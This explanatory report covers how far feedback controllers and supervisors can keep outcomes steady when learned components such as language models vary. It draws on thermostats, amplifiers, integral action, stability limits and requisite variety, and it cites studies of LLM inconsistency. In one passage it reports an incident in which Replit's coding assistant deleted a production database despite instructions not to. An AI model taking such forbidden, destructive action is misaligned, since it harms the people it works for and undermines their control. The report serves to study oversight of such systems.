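# How far high-level control can fix outcomes when the learned parts of a system vary

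## What it means for a controller to fix an outcome

A controller is the part of a system that measures something and acts to keep an outcome where it should be. Engineers have long put controllers on boilers, aircraft and chemical plants, where somebody had designed most of the underlying parts and could describe them. Many newer systems put a controller above a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training or experience rather than a written design, such as an image classifier in a car or a language model that issues commands to other software. A learned component behaves differently after retraining, and even without retraining it may behave differently from one day to the next. The question is how much of that variation a simple controller can keep out of the results.

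### A thermostat above an uneven heater

A thermostat that controls a heater illustrates most of the terms used here. The thermostat is the controller. The plant is whatever the controller acts on, in this case the heater and the room. *Feedback control systems*, Boyd's Stanford lecture notes, uses the same term. The controlled variable is the quantity that the controller measures and corrects, here the room's temperature. The setpoint is the value on the dial, such as 20 °C.

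A disturbance is anything that pushes the controlled variable off the setpoint. The University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* gives opened doors, the weather and the number of people in the house as examples. Disturbances can also start inside the plant (*Principles of Automatic Control*), so a heater that produces less heat this winter than last counts as one.

The thermostat works in a closed loop. Electropedia's *closed-loop control* (2013), the standard definition, describes this as repeatedly measuring the controlled variable, comparing it with a reference and adjusting it towards that reference. A timer that runs the heater for half of every hour works in an open loop, because its schedule doesn't depend on the room's temperature.

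Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than outside. Holding the room at 20 °C then takes 2,000 watts on average, which a 4,000-watt heater supplies on a timer that runs it half the time. Now suppose the heater is replaced.

| Heater | Room with the timer | Room with the thermostat | Running time with the thermostat |
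|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 W | 20 °C | 20 °C | 50% |
| 2,500 W | 12.5 °C | 20 °C | 80% |
| 1,500 W | 7.5 °C | 15 °C | 100% |

With the thermostat, the first two heaters keep the room at the same temperature, apart from a small swing as the heat goes on and off. They still differ in how long they run, which nobody set out to control. The thermostat can't make up for the 1,500-watt heater, which is too weak to reach the set temperature even when it runs constantly. Feedback can also make a system unstable and feed a sensor's errors into it, according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a control textbook.

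Suppose next that a learned program decides when to fire the boiler, and that a cut-out blocks the burner whenever the water passes 90 °C. The cut-out is a supervisor, meaning a controller that watches a component's proposed actions and can block or replace them. The Simplex architecture, an established design for control software, pairs a supervisor with a backup controller. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) uses the word differently. It surveys systems in which the language model is the "supervisor" and slowly adjusts targets while a conventional controller underneath keeps the machine stable. In this report, the supervisor is always the part that can overrule the learned one.

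### How a learned component varies

A heater varies mainly in how much heat it gives, but a learned component can vary between trained versions, between runs on the same input, and between familiar and unfamiliar situations. Correcting one kind of variation may have no effect on the others.

Updates are the obvious source of variation. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave the same questions to successive releases of small open-weight language models, with random sampling switched off. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the score on 3,000 multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 percentage points. But the new model got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly, so it must have gained about 430 others. Some of these changes probably reflect guesswork, since both models failed more than half of the test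 and the old model tended to have low confidence in the answers that were lost. Both models did well on a set of school arithmetic problems, and there the new one got wrong only 31 of the 1,196 that the old one had answered correctly.

Retraining a model from the same recipe can change how well it performs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their random starting weights.

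Which outputs change also depends on the task. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) swapped one version of Anthropic's Claude for another and found that database and login functions stayed largely stable, while tasks with a strict output format drifted. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The paper's tentative explanation is a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but with so few trials, ordinary variation between runs could produce the same result.

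Variation between runs is easy to produce. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports that one model gave 80 different texts when sent the same prompt 1,000 times, even though it was set to always take its most probable next word. A server groups requests into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the order independent of batch size. With that change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test load took 42 seconds instead of 26.

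Fixing the exact wording of an output is often not worth the effort. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined agents, language models that call software tools over several steps, and found that their final wording matched exactly in fewer than 5% of cases even when the sequence of tool calls was identical. These differences in wording did no harm, but variation in tool choice was associated with failure. Agents were right 90.2% of the time where their tool choices were most consistent across runs, compared with 61.2% elsewhere.

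Whether a task succeeds also varies from run to run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task and scored a task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.36 for one that succeeds four times in five. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

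A system's average score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100 over five runs. Yet of 32 scenarios, 15 passed every time, one never passed, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle-physics software, also found steady averages, though 49 of 280 pairings of model and task switched between pass and fail. These averages were steady because ups and downs cancel over enough tasks, not because a controller fixed the outcomes, so they offer little assurance to someone who needs one particular task done. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

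Variation between familiar and unfamiliar situations is the hardest to foresee. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test photographs the classifiers performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy commonly falls when a model is used outside its training conditions, but the wider spread is a worse problem for anyone who swaps components, because a classifier's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

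Even a new phrasing can make a situation unfamiliar to a model. Rabanser's group found that most models handled tool timeouts and errors well, but many still had trouble with instructions that were reworded without changing their meaning.

### Holding, avoiding, reaching

Fixing an outcome means one of three things. The first is holding a quantity near a set value, as when a thermostat keeps the temperature within a small distance of the setpoint after some settling time. The second is keeping the system out of a forbidden region, as when a cut-out prevents water from going above 90 °C. The third is reaching a goal, as when a delivery robot gets a parcel to the right door before the deadline.

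It is usually easier to guarantee that a system avoids a bad outcome than that it reaches a good one, because the controller can often avoid the bad outcome just by refusing actions. If the system is safe now and some always-available action keeps it safe, such as cutting the burner or applying the brakes, the controller can take that action whenever the learned component proposes something dangerous. This keeps the system safe however bad the proposals are, but a boiler whose controller blocks every proposal will never heat anything.

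A controller that only rejects unsafe actions cannot make the system progress toward its goal. Du and Chan describe a common safety filter that replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that keeps the system inside a safe set. If every proposal leads away from the parcel's destination, the filter will pass on safe steps in the wrong direction. The mathematical tools that Du and Chan collect can bound how far a system strays, bring coupled machines into agreement, or keep a state inside a safe set, but none guarantees that a machine will finish an errand described to it in words.

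Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A crude permission system with no built-in knowledge of programming could have prevented this by withholding the right to delete, but no permission system could have made the assistant write good code.

The rule does not hold when stopping is unsafe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Similarly, if the forbidden region is "pipes below 0 °C", switching off the boiler in a hard frost causes the damage, and avoiding that region requires a working heater. In such cases, the system stays safe only if some part of it is competent, either the learned part or a backup.

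### What a guarantee contains

A guarantee is a statement, proved under listed assumptions, that an outcome will hold always or with at least a stated probability. For example, a thermostat that switches the heater on at 19.5 °C is guaranteed to keep a warm room from falling below 19 °C if the street never gets colder than 0 °C, the room never loses more than 100 watts per degree, the heater delivers at least 2,000 watts as soon as it comes on, and the thermometer is never wrong by more than half a degree. An open window breaks the limit on heat loss, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though the thermostat works as well as before.

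With learned components, the conclusion is more often probabilistic. Du and Chan treat a language model's choice of settings as the ideal choice plus an error, and assume that the error exceeds ε with probability at most β(ε). If a change in the settings shifts the machine's commands by at most *L* times as much, an error no larger than ε shifts them by at most *L*ε, and a controller built to tolerate shifts of that size keeps the machine near where it should be. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, because someone still has to establish the bound for an actual model.

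It also matters whether the probability applies to a single call to the model or to a day's work, which may involve many calls. If the error stays within bounds in 99% of calls, the chance that it exceeds them at least once in 100 independent calls is about 63%.

Some guarantees don't cover what people care about. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) discusses an alarm for failing robots with a proven limit on false alarms. The proof assumes exchangeability, roughly that new cases come from the same pool as the ones used to set the alarm. Even when that holds, the limit covers only alarms during runs that were going well, and the alarm may still miss real failures. Updating the robot's learned policy can also break the assumption by changing which situations the robot gets into.

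Testing alone does not fill the gap. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that a safety threshold estimated from tests remains empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. Such evidence can be very good, but it describes only the tested component under the test conditions. As the 50 image classifiers show, it may reveal little about the next component produced by the same process.

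A simple controller on top is appealing because it might make variation in the learned parts matter less. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the hope that a safety argument can rest on the gate that checks actions, not on the learned part behind it, so that engineers can retrain or replace that part without making a new argument. But according to the same paper, a widely used way of certifying such gates violates the conditions this requires.

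Whether a controller is designed to hold, avoid or reach a state, we can ask which outcomes stay the same when someone replaces the learned part and which change. A thermostat keeps the room warm with any heater that meets the 2,000-watt condition, but the running time depends on the heater. With a learned component there are more assumptions, and some of them may describe the component itself, which a new version changes.

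## How feedback hides variation in the parts

A thermostat can hold a room at 20 °C with either of two quite different heaters. For an amplifier, a three-line calculation shows how much of a part's variation still affects the output.

### An amplifier made from unreliable parts

An amplifier multiplies its input by a number, its gain. Call the gain *A* and suppose that it varies. Now measure the output *y*, take a fixed fraction *F* of it, and subtract that from the incoming signal *r*. The amplifier then receives *r* − *Fy*, so

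*y* = *A*(*r* − *Fy*)

*y*(1 + *AF*) = *Ar*

*y*/*r* = *A*/(1 + *AF*)

The last line gives the closed-loop gain. When the product *AF*, the loop gain, is much larger than 1, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, *A* nearly cancels, and the result is close to 1/*F*. With *F* = 0.01:

| Gain of the part, *A* | Gain of the whole loop |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0 |
| 5,000 | 98.0 |
| 1,000 | 90.9 |
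| 100 | 50.0 |

Halving *A* from 10,000 to 5,000 reduces the loop's gain by only 1%. Feedback divides the fractional loss in *A* by 1 + *A*′*F*, where *A*′ is the gain after the change, so the protection depends on how good the replacement part is. In the last row, the replacement is so weak that the loop gain is only 1, and feedback only halves the fractional loss. This protection requires giving up most of the part's gain, so a part that could multiply by 10,000 ends up in a system that multiplies by 99.

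Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, came to this idea through the telephone network. Long-distance calls passed through many amplifiers in a row, and each one's gain drifted with the supply voltage, the temperature and the age of its vacuum tubes. According to Kline, in *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier*, Black first tried to improve the tubes. He then accepted that they would distort the signal and looked for a way to remove the distortion at the output. In 1927, on the ferry to work, he sketched the solution on his newspaper, which was to build an amplifier with far more gain than it needed and use feedback to remove the excess.

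Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, reported that the gain of a feedback amplifier changed by less than 0.01 decibels when the supply rose from 240 to 260 volts. A conventional amplifier's gain would have changed by about 0.7 decibels. The difference matters most in a long chain, such as the 70 amplifiers connected in series in a field trial in Morristown, New Jersey. If all 70 gains drifted by 0.7 decibels in the same direction, the total change would be 49 decibels, an 80,000-fold change in power. At 0.01 decibels each, the total would be 0.7 decibels, or about 17%.

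Feedback does not protect against variation in the feedback path itself. If *F* rises by 10%, from 0.01 to 0.011, the closed-loop gain falls by 9%, from 99.0 to 90.1. Black derived the same result and used it to shape the amplifier's response, which was the inverse of the feedback path's. His scheme worked because the feedback path contained only passive components, which drift far less than tubes do.

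With feedback, then, we need to trust the sensor rather than the part. A learned component can vary a good deal if it is in the position of *A* and a dependable sensor measures its results. But suppose an image classifier counts the defects on a production line, and a controller adjusts the machines to keep the count low. The classifier is now the sensor. The controller will hold the classifier's count at the setpoint, so if a retrained classifier misses half of the defects, the real number will double while the measured number stays the same. The same problem is harder when the measured quantity is how well an AI system's behaviour matches somebody's values.

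### Removing the last of the error

A high loop gain makes the error small but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the thermostat in the same room, with 0 °C outside and a loss of 100 watts per degree, is replaced by a controller that sets the heater to 400 watts for each degree below the 20 °C setpoint. The room settles at 16 °C, where the 4-degree error produces 1,600 watts of heat, equal to the loss. It can't settle at 20 °C, because the heater would be off at zero error. With a worn heater that delivers half of the set power, the room settles at 13.3 °C.

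A designer who knows the room could add a constant 2,000 watts to the order. This gives exactly 20 °C with the good heater but 16.7 °C with the worn one. More generally, a correction computed in advance from a model leaves a lasting error if the model is wrong (*Integral Feedback*, MIT course notes).

Integral action does not need the model. The controller keeps a running total of the error and adds heat in proportion to that total. The total and the heat rise while the room is too cold and fall while it is too warm. The total can stay constant only when the error is zero.

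*PID Control* (Åström and Hägglund, 2020) gives a short proof that integral feedback removes steady-state error. Let the controller's output be *u* = *ke* + *k*ᵢ∫*e* d*t*, where *e* is the error and *k* and *k*ᵢ are fixed numbers, and suppose that everything settles to constant values. If the error settled at a nonzero value, the integral would keep changing, and so would *u*. But *u* has settled, so the error must be zero. The proof uses no description of the plant, so it holds for the good heater, the worn one, and any other plant in which a steady state exists.

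The wear now appears only in the controller's orders, which settle at 2,000 watts with the good heater and 4,000 with the worn one. Anyone who monitors only the room's temperature will miss the wear until the heater reaches its maximum output, so the orders are worth logging too.

An integrator has infinite gain for a constant signal, which Stanford University's *Integral action* describes as infinite loop gain at zero frequency. With infinite gain *A*, the amplifier formula *A*/(1 + *AF*) gives exactly 1/*F*.

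### What the controller must contain

Suppose that changes in outdoor temperature would, without correction, push the room up and down by 8 degrees every 24 hours, and that an integral controller changes its correction by one degree per hour for each degree of error. The correction always lags behind the swing, so some of the swing remains. If the room responds at once to each correction, about a quarter remains, or 2 degrees. A faster integrator of this kind would reduce the remaining swing but not eliminate it.

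To cancel the swing completely, the controller needs a part that oscillates by itself with a 24-hour period. This is an instance of the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham (1975) proved in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* for linear systems, those whose response to two inputs together is the sum of their responses to each. Under this principle, regulation survives small changes in the system's parameters only if the controller uses feedback of the regulated quantity and the loop contains a copy of the process that generates the signals to be followed or cancelled. That copy is an integrator for a constant disturbance and a 24-hour oscillator for a daily swing.

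Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, later gave a version of the principle that needs only sets and functions. When control is perfect, the error is zero, so the controller receives no information from outside. But the disturbance keeps changing, and the controller's output has to change with it. The controller can therefore produce the right output only if it already generates the pattern of those changes internally.

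The designer doesn't need to know much about the plant but has to know what kind of disturbance to expect. If an updated model consistently writes answers 20% too long, the error is constant and an integrator will remove it. Variation between runs has no such pattern for the controller to copy, so it can't be removed this way.

Correcting for random variation can even increase the error. Suppose a language model writes summaries meant to be 200 words long, each misses by a random amount unrelated to the last, and asking for ten fewer words shortens the average summary by ten words. A controller that adjusts the next request by the full amount of the last miss adds the old random error to the new one. The typical miss grows by about 41%, a factor of √2. Correcting by a fifth of each miss increases the typical miss by only about 5% and still eventually removes a constant error.

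### Too much gain, or too late

Integral action guarantees zero error if the system settles, but it may not settle. Suppose a controller adjusts a water heater once a minute. Let *k* be the strength of the controller's correction and *g* the strength of the heater's response, with *g* = 1 for the heater the designer expected. Each adjustment changes the error from *e* to (1 − *kg*)*e*, so the error shrinks toward zero if and only if *kg* is between 0 and 2.

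With *k* = 1.2 and the expected heater, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to −2, then 0.4, then −0.08. If the heater responds twice as strongly, the same controller makes the loop unstable, and the error keeps growing, from 10 to −14 to 19.6 and beyond.

Delay has a similar effect. If the thermometer reading for the expected heater is one minute old, and the water has been 10 degrees off for at least that long, the errors now run 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1. The swings keep growing because the controller is correcting errors that have already gone. With this delay, *kg* has to stay between 0 and 1, which halves the range of heaters that the controller can tolerate.

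A gentler controller tolerates more variation in the heater. At *k* = 0.4, the delayed loop is stable with any heater up to 2.5 times as responsive as expected. But it corrects errors slowly. Even without the delay, it needs about nine minutes to reduce an error to a hundredth of its size, compared with about three minutes at *k* = 1.2. When a part varies, designers usually give up speed so that the controller works with a wider range of parts.

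Black ran into the same problem in amplifiers, whose tendency to break into oscillation was called "singing". He first suspected that an amplifier would sing whenever a signal returned around the loop in step with the original and at least as strong. His experiments showed that this wasn't quite right, and his colleague Harry Nyquist worked out the exact test, which uses the loop's gain and delay at every frequency.

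A language model in a control loop adds delay. Du and Chan treat the model's response time as an ordinary control delay, and a call that times out as a lost message, after which the previous setting stays in force. On this view, a new model that reasons for longer could choose better settings and still destabilise a loop that was stable with its faster predecessor. This is one reason they let the model make only slow adjustments.

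Many industrial control loops work badly. Åström and Hägglund cite a 2002 survey of over 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 98% used PID control, the standard method that combines the present error, its running total and its rate of change. They also cite a consultant's estimate that only half of the loops in paper mills work well, while a quarter are ineffective and a quarter dysfunctional, mostly because of faulty valves and actuators, bad tuning or poor system design. Another consultant found that more than 30% of loops increased short-term variability. The consultants' figures are rough and come from people who sold repairs, but they suggest that "provided a steady state exists" is a hard condition to meet.

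### Error pushed to other frequencies

Even a well-tuned loop can't suppress every disturbance. Let *S* be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at a given frequency, so that *S* = 0.1 means that a tenth of it gets through and *S* = 2 means that feedback doubles it. This is the 1/(1 + *AF*) from the amplifier, worked out separately at each frequency. Hendrik Bode, another Bell Labs theorist, found that for a stable plant

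∫ ln|*S*| d*ω* = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies *ω* from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, so the two areas must cancel. The result assumes that the loop's gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies, which in physical systems it does.

Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second. This creates a negative area of 2.3, which has to be balanced by an equal positive area at other frequencies. If the controller can spread that positive area evenly between 1 and 10 radians per second, disturbances there grow by 29%. If the hardware responds predictably only up to 3 radians per second, the positive area has to fit between 1 and 3, and disturbances there more than triple.

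Stein (2003), a Honeywell control engineer, compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of any. He worried most about unstable plants, which drift away faster and faster when left alone. For such a plant, the integral equals π times the sum of the plant's growth rates, so the designer starts with more dirt.

Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some conditions its nose would diverge at a rate of 6 per second, which doubles any error in about an eighth of a second. Stein took 40 radians per second as the highest frequency at which the hardware was reliable, and required good control up to 3 radians per second. Under those assumptions, no controller could bring the peak of *S* below exp((6π + 3)/40), or about 1.7. Several design teams had argued for years over why none of them could meet the usual military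 safety margins. The aircraft flew only because it received an exemption, and it completed 374 test flights without incident.

In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (2025), NASA's Grauer rechecked this calculation with detailed models of the aircraft. The integral held to every digit he printed. The figure of 40 was also about right, but Stein had attributed it to the airframe and the computers, whereas Grauer traced it to the actuators and the control law. If the usable range depends on the control law, engineers can't determine it beforehand from the hardware alone. When Grauer applied the method to a newer aircraft, the X-59, estimates from the hardware alone were too optimistic. He concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

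When a component varies, the speed of the variation matters as much as its size. Feedback hides slow drift well, has little effect on variation faster than the loop can follow, and amplifies variation at speeds in between.

### Actuators that run out or push the wrong way

Engineers call it saturation when a part is already at its limit, as the 1,500-watt heater was. While it lasts, a change in the error no longer changes the heat, so the loop is effectively open. (Having enough power is a separate matter from having enough different responses, which is the concern of a law called requisite variety.)

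Integral action makes saturation worse. The controller's running total of the error keeps growing while the heater is at its limit. When the weather turns mild, the room overheats until the controller has worked off that total and cuts the heat. Åström and Hägglund describe the usual remedy, which is to feed the difference between the power the controller calls for and the power the heater delivers back into the integrator, so that the total stops growing.

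Saturation in an unstable plant can be fatal. Suppose that an error grows at a rate equal to its own size, and that the controller can push back at a rate of at most 1. The controller can bring back an error of 0.9, but an error of 1.1 will keep growing even if the controller uses full effort. Stein showed the same kind of threshold in a simulation of the X-29, where commands slightly larger than ones it had handled sent the aircraft out of control. A prototype of the Saab Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 when its actuators reached their maximum speed. Saab redesigned the control laws, but another Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993.

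The failure is worse when an actuator's effect has the wrong sign. In the water-heater rule, *g* is then negative, so 1 − *kg* is greater than 1 and the error grows for every positive *k*. An integrator keeps increasing its correction in the wrong direction, and a controller that assumes the original sign cannot recover. Something like this could happen with a learned component if an instruction that made the old version more cautious made the new version less cautious.

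The Chernobyl disaster involved both kinds of failure. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. In Stein's account, the hardware did not fail. The operators had switched off automatic shutdown circuits and withdrawn nearly all of the control rods, and when the power began to climb, the control system could not insert its rods fast enough, even at full speed. That account puts too much blame on the operators. An expert group of the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, later shifted the emphasis of its own conclusions from the staff to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. Inserting the rods could at first strengthen the reaction in the lower part of the core, depending on how power was distributed in the reactor at that moment. The sign of the rods' effect could therefore reverse between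 normal running and an emergency.

### A learned block inside the loop

These limits all concern measurable properties of a heater, such as its strength, delay and sign. A neural network has no single gain, because it may respond weakly to one input and strongly to a similar one. To prove that a loop containing a network is stable, engineers usually settle for an upper limit on how strongly the network can respond.

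The small-gain condition gives the limit for two blocks connected in a loop, where the first block's output is never more than *γ*₁ times its input and the second's is never more than *γ*₂ times its input. A disturbance of size 1 has a size of at most *γ*₁*γ*₂ after one trip round the loop, at most (*γ*₁*γ*₂)² after two, and so on. If *γ*₁*γ*₂ is less than 1, these sizes add up to at most 1/(1 − *γ*₁*γ*₂), and the loop is stable.

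The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because it doesn't account for sign and timing. Black's amplifiers were stable but would fail it, because their loop gains were far above 1. Designers therefore tend to apply it only to the part they can't model. Suppose that a conventional controller halves the water's error every minute, and a network adds a correction that is never larger than *γ* times the error. The new error is at most (0.5 + *γ*) times the old one, so the loop is stable whenever *γ* is below 0.5, whatever the network has learned. If the network also makes a fixed mistake of up to 0.1 degrees, and *γ* is 0.3, the error no longer goes to zero, but it ends up within 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 degrees.

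The hard part is finding *γ*. Testing can't establish it, because the worst input may be one that nobody tried. A simple method is to calculate the most that each layer of the network can amplify a change in its input and multiply the results. This gives a valid bound on how fast the output can change, called a Lipschitz bound, but it is often far too loose to be useful. A network of 50 layers that each amplify by at most 1.5 gets a bound of about 600 million, even if no real input comes close to it. Solving for all the layers together gives tighter bounds but takes much more computation. Designers can instead impose the limit during training by rescaling a layer's weights whenever it exceeds its share of the limit. Every retrained version then satisfies the same bound, so the stability proof still applies. The network may lose some accuracy, because its output can no longer change sharply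 where it should.

Language models fit this scheme poorly because a tiny change in a prompt can switch a number in their text output from 20 to 30 with nothing in between, and no finite Lipschitz bound covers that jump. Du and Chan rely instead on their probabilistic bound on the model's error. A firm limit is possible if the software accepts only settings in a fixed range from the model. But Du and Chan found few systems with a stability proof. None of the earlier reviews they examined, which covered language models in driving, networking and other fields, had a bound on the model's error or a stability proof built on one. They call the shortage of proofs the field's central open problem.

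A proof may also assume a plant that is slightly too simple. By about 1980, control theorists had proved that certain adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains as they run, would remain stable. Charles Rohrs and colleagues, including Stein, tested such controllers in simulation and published the best-known account in 1985. The designer's model of the plant was a simple lag with a time constant of one second, which stays stable under any amount of negative feedback. The simulated plant had an additional lag about 15 times faster, which any real motor or valve might add and a designer might reasonably leave out. With that lag, any feedback gain above about 17 makes the loop oscillate with growing swings.

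Nothing in the adaptive controllers kept their gains below 17. The controllers kept adjusting them as long as any error remained, and the proofs assumed that the error could always be driven to zero. Rohrs's group added a small, persistent disturbance at the output, which no adjustment could remove. The gains crept upwards while the output looked acceptable, until they passed 17 and the system went unstable. The proofs were correct, but they did not cover this plant. Later designs capped the gains or stopped adapting once the error was small, which meant tolerating some remaining error.

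## How much variation a controller can absorb

A powerful controller can still fail because it has too few different responses. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worked out how many it needs.

### Counting responses

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described control as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance sets the row, the controller detects the row and selects a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. He required that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so if the controller always gave the same response, different disturbances would lead to different outcomes.

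Suppose a machine run by learned software overfills each bottle by a whole number of grams from 0 to 7. A controller weighs each bottle and can draw off 0, 2, 4 or 6 grams. The table gives the remaining excess, with a minus sign where the bottle ends up short.

| Overfill | Draw off 0 | Draw off 2 | Draw off 4 | Draw off 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 | −5 |
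| 2 | 2 | **0** | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | **0** | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | **1** | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | **0** |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | **1** |

Each column contains eight different numbers, so the condition holds. With the choices in bold, every bottle ends up either exact or 1 gram over. No rule can produce fewer than two outcomes, because each outcome appears at most once per column and so in at most four of the eight rows.

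By the same reasoning, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinguishable possibilities. He often measured variety in bits by taking its base-2 logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction. Here, 3 bits of disturbance minus 2 bits of response leave at least 1 bit of outcome.

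A controller can have enough responses and still not have the right ones. If the fourth option were to draw off 20 grams instead of 6, the controller would still have four responses but couldn't get below four outcomes. A small number of outcomes can also include large errors. A controller that could draw off 0, 1, 2 or 3 grams could again reach two outcomes, but they would be 0 and 4 grams over. Drawing off as much of the excess as possible would give five outcomes but less excess on average, which most factories would prefer.

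### Blocking everything, or accepting more

Suppose the controller has a fifth option, throwing the bottle away. Every row of the new column has the same outcome, "no bottle", so the condition fails and the bound no longer applies. A controller that always picks this column gets the same outcome with any software, but the factory sells nothing. It could instead correct the even overfills and throw away the odd ones. Every bottle sold would then be filled exactly, but if the eight overfills were equally common, half the bottles would be wasted.

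Ashby extended the law to such cases. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to the number of disturbances divided by the product of *k* and the number of responses. Shutdown is the extreme case, in which *k* equals the number of disturbances, so a boiler cut-out doesn't need a separate response for each thing the software might do. A system can sometimes block disturbances and keep working. A tortoise's shell, one of Ashby's examples, stops both bites and blows without any need to distinguish them, and the tortoise can still walk.

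A coarse target also reduces the number of responses needed. If customers accept anything from 0 to 3 grams over, two responses are enough, because the controller can draw off 4 grams from the fuller bottles and nothing from the rest. If every bottle has to be exact, the controller needs all eight amounts. In general, with *m* acceptable outcomes, the number of responses must be at least the number of disturbances divided by *m*. Keeping water below 90 °C is a very coarse target, since every cooler temperature is acceptable.

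The choice of target also affects the number of rows. Two behaviours that lead to the same outcome under every response belong in the same row. For example, all the 200-word summaries a language model could write count as one disturbance to a controller that only regulates length. The law is a fact about tables, as Ashby stressed, and no experiment could overturn it. Whether it limits a particular controller depends on how the table is drawn up.

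### Counting what the controller can see

In Ashby's game, the controller always sees the row. But if the scale shows only whether a bottle is overfilled by more than 3 grams, even a controller that can draw off any amount can't distinguish a 4-gram excess from a 7-gram one.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a limit for this situation. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 3 bits for eight equally likely states, 2 bits for four, and zero when the state is certain. Their result is

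Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves with feedback. Δ*H*(open) is the largest reduction it could achieve with a fixed action, and *I* is the information its measurement carries about the state. For each bit of information it measures, the controller can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Drawing off a fixed amount shifts every bottle equally and removes no uncertainty, so Δ*H*(open) is zero for the bottles. The crude scale supplies 1 bit. If the eight overfills are equally likely, the controller can at best reduce the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, or four equally likely outcomes, by drawing off 0 or 4 grams. Reducing it further would require a better scale, since adding more responses wouldn't help.

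The limit also holds when the sensor makes mistakes. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd considered a system that starts in state 0 or 1 and a controller that can leave the state alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information about the state. A controller that acts on this measurement leaves the system in the wrong state 10% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, exactly as much as the measurement provided.

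Shutdown needs no measurement here either, because an action that sends every state to the same result reduces entropy without any information about the state. That reduction counts toward Δ*H*(open). The controller needs to measure when the right response differs from case to case.

Repeating a measurement may not help. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that over a series of control steps, only information that earlier measurements didn't supply reduces the entropy further. Weighing the same bottle twice on the crude scale adds nothing, and a second monitor with the same blind spot as the first similarly does little to catch what the first one misses.

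### When deviations grow between measurements

An error in one bottle does not affect the next. But in an unstable system, an error and any uncertainty about its size grow until the controller corrects the error, so the controller needs a steady supply of information.

Suppose a deviation doubles at every step and the controller can locate it only to within a range of width *w*. After the next doubling, the range is 2*w* wide. A one-bit message can identify which half contains the deviation, which brings the width back to *w*. But if each step also adds a new disturbance with a spread of *d*, the width grows to *w* + *d*, then *w* + 2*d*, and so on, so one bit per step is not quite enough. With three possible messages, or about 1.58 bits, the new width is 2*w*/3 + *d*, and over repeated steps the width settles at 3*d*.

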